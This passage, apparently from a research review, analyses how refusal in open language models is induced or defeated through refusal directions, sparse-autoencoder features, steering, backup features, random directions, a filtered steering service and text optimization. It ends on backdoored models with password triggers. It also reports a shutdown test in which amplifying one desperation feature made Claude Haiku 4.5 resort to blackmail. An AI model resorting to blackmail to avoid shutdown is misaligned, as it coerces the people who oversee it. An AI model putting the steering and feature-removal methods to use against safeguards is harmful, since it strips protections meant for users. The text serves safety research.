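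Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Gemma 2 9B then refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse, but also at least 93% of those it should answer. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusals. For example, the direction derived from requests that assumed the model had a body made it stress that it is not human.

Removing refusal was harder than inducing it. In a test pool covering all 11 categories, removing any one category's direction from Gemma undid at most 14% of refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories undid 81%. The figures were 39% and 70% in Llama 3 8B, and 74% and 87% in an older Qwen model, where a single category's direction came close to the mixed one. An attacker wants to remove refusal, so the many directions that can induce it are a poor guide to what would defeat it.

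### What features add

Joad and colleagues used public dictionaries for Gemma and Llama to explain why such different directions act so similarly. For each category, they picked the ten features that were active more often on refused requests than on answered ones. Steering along the average of those ten features' directions reproduced the effect of the full refusal direction. Random sets of features had a much weaker and more erratic effect, so the result does not come just from disturbing the model. A small group of features recurred across categories, and a larger group was specific to one subject or style of refusal. The 11 directions are thus roughly different mixtures of a shared set of features.

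*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks one small model's refusal direction into features for tone, including hedges, official-sounding language, polite phrasing and apology. Only one of them, which produces the usual opening word of a refusal, accounts for the direction's causal effect. The feature that best separated refusals from wrong answers was a hedge, so ranking features by how well they track refusal would have put the wrong one first.

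In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied how features influence one another in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they searched for small sets of features whose suppression made the model comply with harmful requests. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for every category, and the team called these refusal features. They treated the features specific to some categories as harm features.

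If harm features trigger refusal features, suppressing the harm features should make the refusal features less active. The team tested this, using a random set of features 100 times as large for comparison. They also compared jailbreaks with plainly worded versions of the same requests, to see which features became less active.

| Average fall in activity | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
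| Refusal features, when harm features are suppressed | 48% | 51% |
| Refusal features, when random features are suppressed | 5% | 19% |
| Refusal features, in successful jailbreaks | 73% | 40% |
| Refusal features, in failed jailbreaks | 18% | 10% |
| Harm features, in successful jailbreaks | 49% | 10% |

The control is convincing evidence that harm features feed into refusal features. In Llama, successful jailbreaks barely changed the harm features but substantially weakened the refusal features, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Suppressing Llama's harm features without also suppressing its refusal features rarely led it to comply. Someone searching a dictionary for harmful subjects would mostly find harm features, which have little direct effect on whether the model refuses, at least in Llama.

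Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the search covered only features that point roughly along the refusal direction, so it would have missed any that affect refusal in another way.

### Strengthening refusal

Amplifying a refusal feature shows how precisely it controls refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They recorded which features were active while the model refused one harmful request, which gave them fewer than 100 candidates. They then amplified candidates to see which increased refusals on other requests. Several, but not all, did, and the team used the strongest in its main tests.

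| Measure | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
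| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The feature clearly affects refusal, including in multi-turn jailbreaks, where an attacker works toward a harmful request over several messages. But it also affects much else. Under strong steering, the model's mathematics score fell by more than half, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. The steered model also chose option C far more often than any other.

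O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the model refusing a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. To check whether the damage was specific to refusal, they amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, which could lower the scores even more. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this kind of steering in general rather than from a special link between refusal and ability.

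In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, steering similarly raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 80% but lowered the mathematics score from 79% to 61%. These side effects matter for steering as a defense, and they make it harder to use steering as evidence of what a feature does.

### Amplifying features linked to harm

An attacker would instead want to make the model's answers more harmful. In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether amplifying features linked to a prompt's harmful content does this. They used 265 harmful prompts in 14 categories and public dictionaries for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each prompt, they selected small groups of features that were active on its harmful words and amplified them one layer at a time. A language model scored each answer from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful).

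Steered answers scored higher than unsteered answers to the same prompts in 1,798 of 10,306 cases (17.4%). The increases were concentrated in layers 14 to 25, although one category peaked at layer 7. When Das and colleagues amplified the same features on harmless rewrites of the prompts, the rate fell to 6.0%. They conclude that the features are largely specific to the prompt and that amplifying them can be enough to break a model's safety training.

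The headline figure is much weaker than it sounds, because the criterion counts any increase. An answer that moves from 1 to 2 counts as much as one that moves from 1 to 5, and only 4.8% of the answers that began at 1 reached 4 or 5. Some increases may also be noise. If a judge's scores shifted by one point on a fifth of repeated runs, up as often as down, about 10% of answers would meet the criterion without any steering. A fairer measure would subtract the number of scores that fell from the number that rose.

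Das and colleagues don't report a random-direction control, which would have addressed much of this. The harmless rewrites don't replace that control because they vary the prompt rather than the features. A harmless question gives the model little opportunity to write something harmful, so one would expect fewer increases on the rewrites even if the features were arbitrary. Without the control, the result about layers is also ambiguous. Layers 14 to 25 may contain features that promote harm, or they may be where a push in any direction is most likely to disrupt the model's answer.

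Two other details call for caution. Some of the groups that worked had labels about weather forecasts and graphics code (the next section returns to steering with unrelated features). The main experiments also appear to have used the raw version of Gemma 2 2B, not the chat version, which is trained to refuse. On the chat version of the larger Gemma 2 9B, steering in any one layer changed the answers to at most a few prompts.

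The team compared its method with one that searches for text to add to the prompt that will change the features in a single layer. The text search produced 26 answers with the top score of 5, against 17 for feature steering. The counts are not directly comparable, because the text search covered all 265 prompts, while many prompts yielded no usable group of features to steer. Still, the comparison gives no sign that picking out features found a greater number of severe failures. Amplifying features sometimes made answers more harmful, but the study doesn't show that those particular features were responsible.

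### Backup features

The experiments so far concern features that are active when the model refuses, but Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that some normally inactive features also matter to refusal. They tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 861 harmful prompts and, for each prompt, looked for a small set of features whose removal made the model comply.

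Removing selected sets of features produced jailbreaks for 70% of prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Across all prompts, these sets included 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no jailbreaks in Llama and five in Gemma, so the effect clearly depends on which features are removed.

The team found that 77 of the 110 features in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts in question. Removing an inactive feature should do nothing, since its contribution is already zero. But when the team removed only the active features, successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma.

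The model still refuses because the silent features are backups that switch on when the active ones are removed. Researchers call this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. In Llama, 74% of the backups switched on after the originally active features were removed.

To see what the backups do, the team amplified them on harmless requests. When asked about the benefits of meditation, Gemma called it potentially harmful, and with stronger amplification it called meditation illegal and refused to answer. Llama produced only garbled text containing the word "no", so the evidence that its backups promote refusal is weaker.

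It is also somewhat unclear how the backups work in Llama. About 97% of those that switched on did so at the marker that opens every text, which Yeo and colleagues had excluded from their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative. Some of the activity may therefore be an artifact of the dictionary. However, an artifact would not easily explain why so many jailbreaks failed when the team left the silent features in place.

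Backup features make a list of active features misleading. Someone might remove a feature that is active during refusals, see no change, and conclude that it is irrelevant, when another feature has taken over. Finding the backups requires removing features in combination, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of features.

The labels would not have helped much. Most of the features that Prakash and colleagues found had labels about programming or punctuation. Human readers also used the labels and example text to assign harm categories to a sample of features, and their choices agreed only 13% of the time with the categories in which the features were active.

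### Features that a jailbreak keeps silent

Backup features switch on when others are removed. A jailbreak can also switch off a feature that would otherwise contribute to a refusal. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) studied this in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, using transcoders instead of SAEs. About 99% of a transcoder's features are inactive on any given prompt, and most methods ignore them.

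A feature can be inactive because nothing in the text activates it or because other features suppress it. Suppose a feature for formal language becomes active when its total input exceeds 2. In a legal question that contains a joke, the legal vocabulary might contribute +5 and features for humor −4, for a total of 1, so the formal-language feature's activation is zero. A chess feature's activation is also zero, because nothing in the text concerns chess. A list of active features omits both, although removing the joke would activate the formal-language feature.

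Swain and Dutta began with 50 candidate safety features per model, chosen because they were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones. They removed the candidates one at a time, and for 78 to 100% of them, depending on the model, the removal turned at least one refusal into compliance. Changing one refusal is a small effect, but some features had a much larger one. In Gemma 3 4B, removing one feature reversed 82.5% of the tested refusals in which it was active.

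Such large effects from single features are hard to reconcile with Prakash and colleagues' results. In Gemma 2 2B, for instance, Swain and Dutta reversed up to 81% of refusals with one feature, while Prakash and colleagues succeeded on only a third of prompts even with sets of features. The studies used different prompts, judges and kinds of dictionary, and Swain and Dutta used the raw version of the model, whose refusals may be easier to reverse. A feature's measured importance evidently depends a good deal on these choices.

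Next, they compared refused requests with jailbreaks that framed the same requests differently. They report ten features for each of three chat models. Under the jailbreaks, 20 of the 30 features became less active, and other features suppressed 19 of those 20 more strongly. In the most extreme case, in Qwen3 1.7B, suppression quadrupled and the feature lost 80% of its activity. But the Gemma feature whose removal reversed 82.5% of refusals became 16% more active under the jailbreaks, so a feature can be necessary for refusal without being the one that a jailbreak suppresses.

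These comparisons don't prove that the suppression caused the compliance, because the wording changed too. So Swain and Dutta left the refused prompts unchanged and amplified only the features that suppress each safety feature. At the strongest setting, the safety feature's activity fell by an average of 42% and the model complied with 29% of the prompts. When they amplified random active features from the same layers instead, the safety feature's activity fell by 6% and the model complied with 5%. This is good evidence that suppression can cause compliance.

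Their method for ranking features is less convincing. It multiplies three numbers: how strongly the prompts drive a feature, how strongly other features suppress it, and how often removing it reverses a refusal. The first two are measured relative to the average, so both can be negative and still have a positive product. A feature with below-average drive (−0.7) and below-average suppression (−0.7) gets +0.49 from those two terms, although the score should be high only when both are strong. Several of the high-ranking features in Gemma 3 4B scored well in this way. The suppression experiment doesn't use the ranking formula, so this flaw doesn't affect its result.

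Restoring a silenced feature rarely makes the model refuse again. When Swain and Dutta returned single features in Gemma 2 2B to the activity they had on the refused prompt, the model went back to refusing in only 27 of 182 cases (14.8%), presumably because other parts of the refusal mechanism had also been disrupted.

An attacker reading a dictionary would therefore need to know about the features that suppress the safety features, as well as the safety features themselves. The suppressing features may concern harmless topics such as fiction or technical writing, and their labels would not connect them to safety. Comparing a plainly worded request with a successful jailbreak can reveal the suppressed features, because they are active on the plain request, but the attacker must already have the jailbreak.

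### Predicting which features matter

Testing every feature by steering is slow, so predicting which ones have an effect would be useful. In May 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team proposed predicting this from a feature's downstream connections, meaning the later features it promotes or suppresses.

In the team's example, a model answers "What is the color of grass?" in one word. Two features with nearly identical descriptions are active. Both respond to text about green and make words for green more likely. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other changes nothing.

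Their connections explain the difference. The feature that changes the answer feeds into features for naming colors in various languages, including one that makes the model say "green". The other feeds into features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. This second feature should therefore matter when someone asks for the hexadecimal value of green. Suppressing it in that case does change the answer, from the code for green to the code for blue.

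The team measured each connection from the model's weights and from how often the two features are active together, so that connections that rarely come into play count for less. It then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one changed the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be the one. The score is

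(rank given to the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

which is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for guessing. With four features, putting the correct one second gives 1/3.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| That text, and the words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| That text, and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
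| All three | 0.355 |

The first row is the most discouraging result for using a dictionary as a map. Most labels are based on the text that activates a feature, and predictions from that text were barely better than guessing. The test was deliberately difficult because the features in each group were chosen to look alike, so labels should do better on a more varied list. But a search for one safety-related concept tends to return a group of similar features like these. Connections improved the predictions only modestly, and with ten groups the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

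The team also tried the method on a safety test in which an assistant faces shutdown and can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to do so. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features for discussing it. Amplifying that one feature made the model resort to blackmail, but amplifying the others had no effect.

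Downstream connections would help an attacker as well as an auditor. Anthropic's models and dictionaries are private, but Swain and Dutta computed similar connections from transcoders that anyone can download.

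## Do feature labels show which features weaken refusal?

A feature's label is a poor guide to whether amplifying the feature will weaken refusal. Amplifying many features with harmless labels weakens it, and so does amplifying many random directions. This may be why some of the features that Das and colleagues amplified seemed to weaken refusal despite having labels about weather forecasts and graphics code.

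### Steering in random directions

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) measured how often steering makes chat models comply with harmful requests that they normally refuse. It tested Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on up to 100 requests in ten categories of harm. The random directions used for steering are lists of random numbers scaled to length one, so they have no intended meaning. Steering strength was set relative to the typical size of the model's activations, which makes it roughly comparable across models and layers.

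Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each answer was safe or unsafe. It was instructed to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe, so that these failures did not count as jailbreaks. People checked 100 answers that Qwen3-8B had judged unsafe and agreed on 94.

In the February 2026 version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, steering in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1 and 13%, depending on the model. The paper's abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the same range. It replaces the range of 2 to 27% in the 2025 version, which steered more strongly in its test on 100 requests. The rates depend on the settings, but steering in a direction that has no meaning can still make a model comply.

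Other kinds of misconduct seem harder to cause by accident. When Vetter and colleagues amplified random features, the models almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The two studies used different models and amplification strengths, but it makes sense that interrupting a trained behavior is easier than producing a malicious one. If so, comparing against random features is more important in experiments on refusal than in most others.

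### What makes a good control

Random directions and random features from the same dictionary are both useful controls. Comparing a feature with random directions tests whether the dictionary adds anything to steering in an arbitrary direction, while comparing it with random features tests whether the choice of feature matters.

He et al. used random features as a control when they tried to strengthen refusal in two chat versions of Qwen3. Amplifying their chosen feature raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts to 93% or more in the 4-billion-parameter model, while amplifying a random feature lowered it almost to zero. The increase was therefore not a general effect of steering. The low refusal rate with a random feature doesn't prove that the model complied, because a garbled answer isn't a refusal either.

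*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) removed features instead of amplifying them, and its random control seems to give the opposite result. In Gemma 2 9B, removing a large group of features chosen for their similarity to the refusal direction led to coherent harmful answers on 21.9% of prompts, compared with 1.5% for a random group of the same size.

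The two results are compatible because most features are inactive on any given prompt, so removing random ones usually changes the activations very little. Luo and colleagues report the size of both changes for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where the chosen group changed the activations about 14 times as much as the random group. This control therefore can't show what an equally large random change would have done.

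The same study also shows that the measured rate of harmful answers can depend heavily on the judge. After the team removed a large group of refusal-related features from Gemma 2 2B, one automatic judge rated 47.7% of the answers as coherent and harmful, while a second, which checked whether the answer carried out the request, counted only 0.8%. Korznikov and colleagues used a single judge, so their comparison with human ratings is important evidence that the effect is real.

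### Are features worse than random directions?

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a dictionary published by Goodfire. Across the 100 requests, the model complied with harmful requests at the same average rate, 4.6%, whether it was steered with features or with random directions. An attacker who picked features at random would therefore have done no better than one who picked random directions without a dictionary.

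However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the team steered the random directions halfway through the model's 32 layers but the features at layer 19, the only layer this dictionary covers. In the team's tests of different layers, random steering worked best around the middle and much less well in later layers. The features might therefore have done better than the random directions if the team had steered both at the same layer.

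A smaller test did compare features and random directions under identical conditions, and features raised compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more. But the test used only one harmful request, and success on one request predicted success on others poorly. The low end of that range could also be noise, because at compliance rates near 5%, two samples of 1,000 directions would often differ by a point by chance.

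Luo and colleagues show how much the choice of layers can matter. In Gemma 2 9B, removing features at one layer produced 7 to 10 percentage points more harmful answers than pushing against refusal at every layer, with the total disturbance kept about equal. When they concentrated the push on the same layer as the features, removing features produced 3 to 29 points fewer. Removing features had looked efficient only because they had spread the push over the whole model.

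The equal averages in Llama don't prove that features and random directions are equally dangerous, and results from one dictionary may not hold for others. The evidence suggests that any average advantage features have over random directions is small. That advantage matters even less to someone with the model's weights, because removing the refusal direction is far more effective than steering along a typical feature. Korznikov and colleagues also report that combining random directions can produce a direction that weakens refusal much more broadly, though not in every model.

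### How much features differ

The features varied widely around the 4.6% average. Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke refusal on at least one of the 100 requests, 353 on at least five, and the strongest on 35.

Suppose first that all features were equally potent, and that each had an independent 4.6% chance of success on every request. The chance that a feature would fail on all 100 would be

(1 − 0.046)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.009

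which is just under 1%. In fact, 183 features, or 18.3%, never succeeded. Some requests are easier to break than others, but this can't explain the gap. For a given average, the chance of failing on every request is highest when all requests are equally hard, so unequal requests would make the expected share even smaller. Similar requests might also succeed or fail together, which would increase the number of features that never succeed. But Korznikov and colleagues found little carryover from one request to another, even within the same category of harm.

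Features must therefore differ in potency. To see by how much, suppose instead that potency follows an exponential distribution, in which most features are weak and progressively fewer are strong. With an average of 4.6 successes per feature, the chance of exactly k successes is then approximately

P(k) = (1/5.6) × (4.6/5.6)ᵏ

| | If all features were equally potent | If potency varied exponentially | Observed |
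|---|---|---|---|
| Features that never succeed | 0.9% | 17.9% | 18.3% |
| Features that succeed on at least 5 requests | 49% | 37% | 35.3% |
| Successes for the strongest of 1,000 features | 12 or 13 | about 36 | 35 |

The exponential assumption fits surprisingly well, given that it takes only the average from the data. It also explains why success rarely carries over from one request to another, even though some features are much stronger than others. Under this assumption, a feature that succeeds on one request would succeed on another about 9% of the time, twice the average rate. The strongest feature looks more like the end of a continuous range than a special switch for refusal.

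Random directions seem to vary in much the same way. In the same model, 387 of 1,000 succeeded on at least five requests, again well below the 49% expected if all were equally potent. So some directions happen to disturb refusal more than others without any difference in meaning, and features may differ for the same reason.

### Why the labels don't help

The features that weakened refusal most had harmless labels. Korznikov and colleagues highlight one labeled "brand identity", which a safety reviewer would have little reason to question. Someone might amplify it for a legitimate purpose, such as adjusting the style of marketing copy.

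Goodfire had already removed toxic features from this dictionary, so nearly all of the 1,000 features probably had harmless labels. The features that weakened refusal most would then have harmless labels whether or not labels were informative. The study shows that a feature with a harmless label can still weaken refusal, but it does not show that harmful labels are uninformative. A fuller test would have reviewers rank the features of an unfiltered dictionary by how suspicious their labels look, then compare that ranking with the number of requests for which each feature breaks refusal.

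The strongest features are almost at right angles to the refusal direction, so looking for features that point along it doesn't offer a way to find them without labels. Korznikov and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.027 between the 30 strongest features and the refusal direction. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of around 0.016 (1/√4096), positive or negative.

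That result rules out only the simplest explanation. As the previous section described, refusal can involve several directions, and a feature could overlap with one the team did not test. A push can also disturb refusal indirectly, because every later layer computes from the changed activation. Korznikov and colleagues favor an indirect explanation, but they did not trace the effect through the model.

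Two other studies offer different explanations for steering vectors, which are directions that researchers build for a particular purpose instead of taking from a dictionary. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors for various behaviors can raise the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, and attributes this to overlap with the part of the activation space involved in refusal. A vector built from examples of a behavior may also partly encode refusal, especially if the behavior affects how readily a model agrees to things. A feature for branding is less likely to encode refusal.

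*Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors learned from harmless data, including vectors meant to make a model answer in JSON, also made jailbreaks more successful. The vectors made the usual opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the model's representation of harmful prompts closer to that of harmless ones. JSON answers seldom begin with an apology, so a formatting vector could weaken refusal just by changing how answers begin. The label "JSON formatting" would be accurate, but a reader could not infer this effect from it.

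### Goodfire's removal of harmful features

Goodfire's steering service was a practical test of screening features by content. Before launch, Goodfire removed features related to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behavior. McGrath and colleagues write that most of the harmful material in these dictionaries concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, reflecting the chat data used for training.

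Korznikov and colleagues tried the "brand identity" feature on this service, using its default steering settings. Llama complied with several requests it should have refused. Some answers began with a disclaimer or presented the harmful material as fiction, but still supplied it. Goodfire's input and output filters evidently did not stop these answers. A handful of examples with one feature can't show how often the problem occurred, but they confirm that the effect was not limited to the researchers' own setup.

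Removing features by subject still does some good. A feature for graphic violence could make an answer more violent, and removing it takes away an easy way to do that. But screening features by what they add to an answer will miss those that cause harm by weakening refusal. The harmful content then comes from the user's request and the model's own knowledge, and the feature only has to disrupt the model's usual refusal.

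Better labels would not necessarily solve this. Goodfire wrote its labels by showing a language model text that activated each feature at a range of strengths. The company acknowledged that this process worked poorly for many of the most influential features, which often activate on punctuation or special formatting tokens. The labels tended to describe those tokens and miss the contextual information the features carried. Goodfire suggested basing labels on the effects of changing a feature, which would come closer to what a safety reviewer needs, but the reviewer would still have to think of testing harmful requests.

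Goodfire's tests of steering quality did not check whether features weaken refusal. According to *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, Goodfire asked models to adopt styles such as pirate speech or melancholy while they answered greetings, creative writing tasks and factual questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored whether the answers were relevant and showed the intended behavior coherently. None of these tasks gives the model a reason to refuse, so a feature could get the top score and still make the model comply with a harmful request.

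A provider could instead steer each feature and see whether the model still refuses. With a dictionary of 64,000 features and 100 harmful requests, the provider would have to judge 6.4 million answers at a single steering strength. Korznikov and colleagues argue that comprehensive screening is impractical, because a feature that doesn't weaken refusal on one set of requests may weaken it on another.

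A short test could still catch the most potent features, though it would miss many moderate ones. If a provider tested each feature on ten of the 100 requests, drawn at random, the strongest feature, which breaks 35 of the 100, would pass only about 1% of the time. A feature that breaks five would pass 58% of the time. Testing on all 100 requests and rejecting any feature that breaks even one would have removed 82% of the features that Korznikov and colleagues sampled.

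### Predicting side effects without labels

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tries to predict the side effects of steering a feature from measurements made without steering. It covers 300 features in each of four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The predictors include how closely a feature's direction overlaps with others, how often it is active and with which other features, and how strongly it directly affects which words the model outputs.

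Duan steered each feature on passages from Wikipedia and measured two properties:

stability = average cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, between the change in the model's output on one passage and the average change over all passages

collateral = (number of later features that change noticeably) / (size of the change in the model's output)

A stability of 1 would mean the feature always shifts the output along the same line. High collateral means steering disturbs many other features relative to the effect it achieves.

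The predictors worked moderately well. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured numbers of later features disturbed was between 0.38 and 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Duan then used the predictions to choose features and steered them on new passages. In Llama, the features with the best predicted scores caused about a quarter less collateral than those with the worst, but were not significantly more stable. In GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, they caused less collateral and were more stable. The most useful predictor in GPT-2 was overlap with other features. In Llama, the direct effect on word choice best predicted collateral, and the length of the feature's direction best predicted stability. A provider would therefore have to fit the method again for each model and dictionary.

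Even the features with the best predictions had an average stability of only 0.22 in Llama. The same push changed the output quite differently from passage to passage, which fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that a feature rarely weakens refusal across many requests. If a feature's effect depends so heavily on the text, no single label could describe it fully.

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar et al., 2026) predicts how strongly one must steer a feature to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbors in the dictionary generally needed less steering, probably because neighboring features overlap, as in the toy dictionary, where steering toward French also changed the response for chess. If a feature's neighbors also promote refusal, steering that feature strengthens them too. The rank correlation between crowding and the required strength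 was −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B, but no stronger than −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B.

These predictions are about strengthening refusal, and Khan and colleagues leave suppression and side effects to later work. The experiment also has no random-direction control. All 300 features the team tested in Llama eventually reached the threshold, so a random direction might have reached it too. The keyword-based measure of refusal missed over 40% of real refusals, so it might also have missed changes in how the model refused.

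The two studies suggest that features that are easier to steer might also have wider side effects. Crowded features were easier to steer in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and they disturbed more of the model in Duan's GPT-2 experiment. However, neither study measured both effects in the same model.

Neither study measured whether steering makes a model comply with harmful requests. Wikipedia passages contain no requests to refuse, so steering a feature could have little collateral effect on them and still disrupt refusal elsewhere. It would take fairly little work to compute Duan's predictors for the 1,000 features that Korznikov and colleagues steered, then check whether they identify the features that made the model comply with the largest number of harmful requests.

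## Can someone find text that activates a chosen feature?

Anyone with a copy of a model can usually find text that activates a chosen feature, often more strongly than anything in a large corpus. That text is much less certain to make the model behave as it does under steering. An attacker using a deployed service can usually send only text, so steering results matter to them only if text can reproduce the effect.

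### Searching a corpus

The simplest way to find text that activates a feature is to search a large body of existing text, as researchers do when they label features. A single pass covers every feature in the dictionary, so searching for one feature takes nearly as much compute as searching for thousands. For public dictionaries, Neuronpedia often shows the passages that activate each feature most strongly next to its label, so an attacker may not have to run the search.

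However, a corpus search can return only what the corpus contains. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) point out that the searched text is usually smaller than the model's training data, and that a search cannot separate concepts that tend to occur together. If nearly all the pirate speech in a corpus comes from children's stories, the top passages won't show whether a feature responds to pirate speech or to children's stories.

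### Constructing text by optimization

Feature visualization constructs an activating input instead of looking for one. Researchers developed it for image models, where they could start from random pixels and adjust each pixel slightly in whatever direction made a feature more active. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, presented the first successful version that produces reasonably natural text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), searches for a text t with a high score:

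score(t) = f(t) − λ C(t)

Here f(t) is how strongly the text activates the feature, and C(t) measures how unnatural the text is. C(t) is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty for unnatural text. Without this penalty, the search tends to produce gibberish.

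One of their test cases was a single neuron in Pythia 12B, an open model, that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." (They worked with neurons and directions, not SAE features, but the method is the same.) Two of the texts that the search found illustrate the trade-off:

| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
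| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

The odd text scores better than the natural one only when λ is below about 0.66. A typical 12-token snippet of ordinary text has a cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the natural text is within the normal range and the odd one is far outside it. Because the best λ differs from feature to feature, the method keeps eight texts at a time and scores each with a different λ.

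The search also found triggers that a corpus search would probably miss. The neuron responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and it responds more strongly to "i.e. for example" than to "i.e." or "for example" alone. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the constructed texts activated it somewhat more than the best passages from 500 million tokens of ordinary text.

This advantage can disappear when the text must be natural. When Thompson and colleagues targeted random directions instead of neurons, optimization beat a scan of 100 million tokens only if unnatural text was allowed. With cross-entropy limited to 6, the scan did slightly better.

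### Why text is hard to optimize

A search for text that activates a feature has to replace whole tokens, because no token lies partway between "ship" and "boat" in the way that a pixel can become slightly brighter. Trying every combination is infeasible. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁵⁴ different texts of ten tokens.

EPO therefore uses the model's gradients to guess which token replacements will raise the activation. A gradient describes how the activation would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token. Replacing the token is a large change, so the guess is often wrong. Cardoso and colleagues checked the guesses for 50 features. The replacements that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the gradient-based ranking, although the largest gains were more common near the top.

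The search can also get stuck at a text that no single replacement improves, even though a much better text exists. Suppose a feature responds to a word that the model splits into two tokens. Inserting only one of them makes the text less natural and may not activate the feature, so the search rejects it and never reaches the pair. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "example" neuron from different random starting texts, and the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. So a single failed run is weak evidence that no activating text exists.

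### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) was the first systematic test of such methods on SAE features. It uses 205 hand-picked features from public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages.

The team also tried two improvements to EPO, both meant to help it escape from dead ends. In one, GPT-4o periodically rewrites the candidate texts. In the other, the search keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and has a second language model fill in the rest. The detailed results cover the 102 Gemma features and compare each method with the most strongly activating passages from a corpus:

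| Method | Features on which it beat the corpus | Average activation (corpus maximum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95% | 3.1 |
| EPO with rewriting by GPT-4o | 95% | 3.6 |
| EPO with refilling | 97% | 3.8 |
| Gradient search without a naturalness penalty | 69% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o alone, given the label and top passages | 17% | 0.45 |

Constructed text activates most of these features clearly more strongly than corpus text. One feature seemed to represent present-day celebrities, based on its top corpus passages, but the search found text about famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. GPT-4o did badly on its own, so knowing a feature's label and best examples is not enough to activate it strongly.

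The averages are less reliable than the win rates. The same results list one corpus passage at 35 times the corpus maximum, which should be impossible, so that reference value must be wrong for at least one feature. The win rates don't depend on it because they compare two texts on the same feature.

The figures also count only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The upper limit is generous, because at 9 the model gives the tokens an average probability of about 1 in 8,000. Some of the winning texts would therefore probably look strange to a reader or be flagged by a filter. The limit isn't directly comparable to Thompson and colleagues' limit of 6, because cross-entropy depends on the model and the length of the text. The team also excluded features active on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens, and the features behind unusual misbehavior could well be that rare.

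### Finding a hidden trigger

ContextBench also includes models with backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the input contains a planted trigger. Three models were trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The search had to recover the password from the bad behavior alone.

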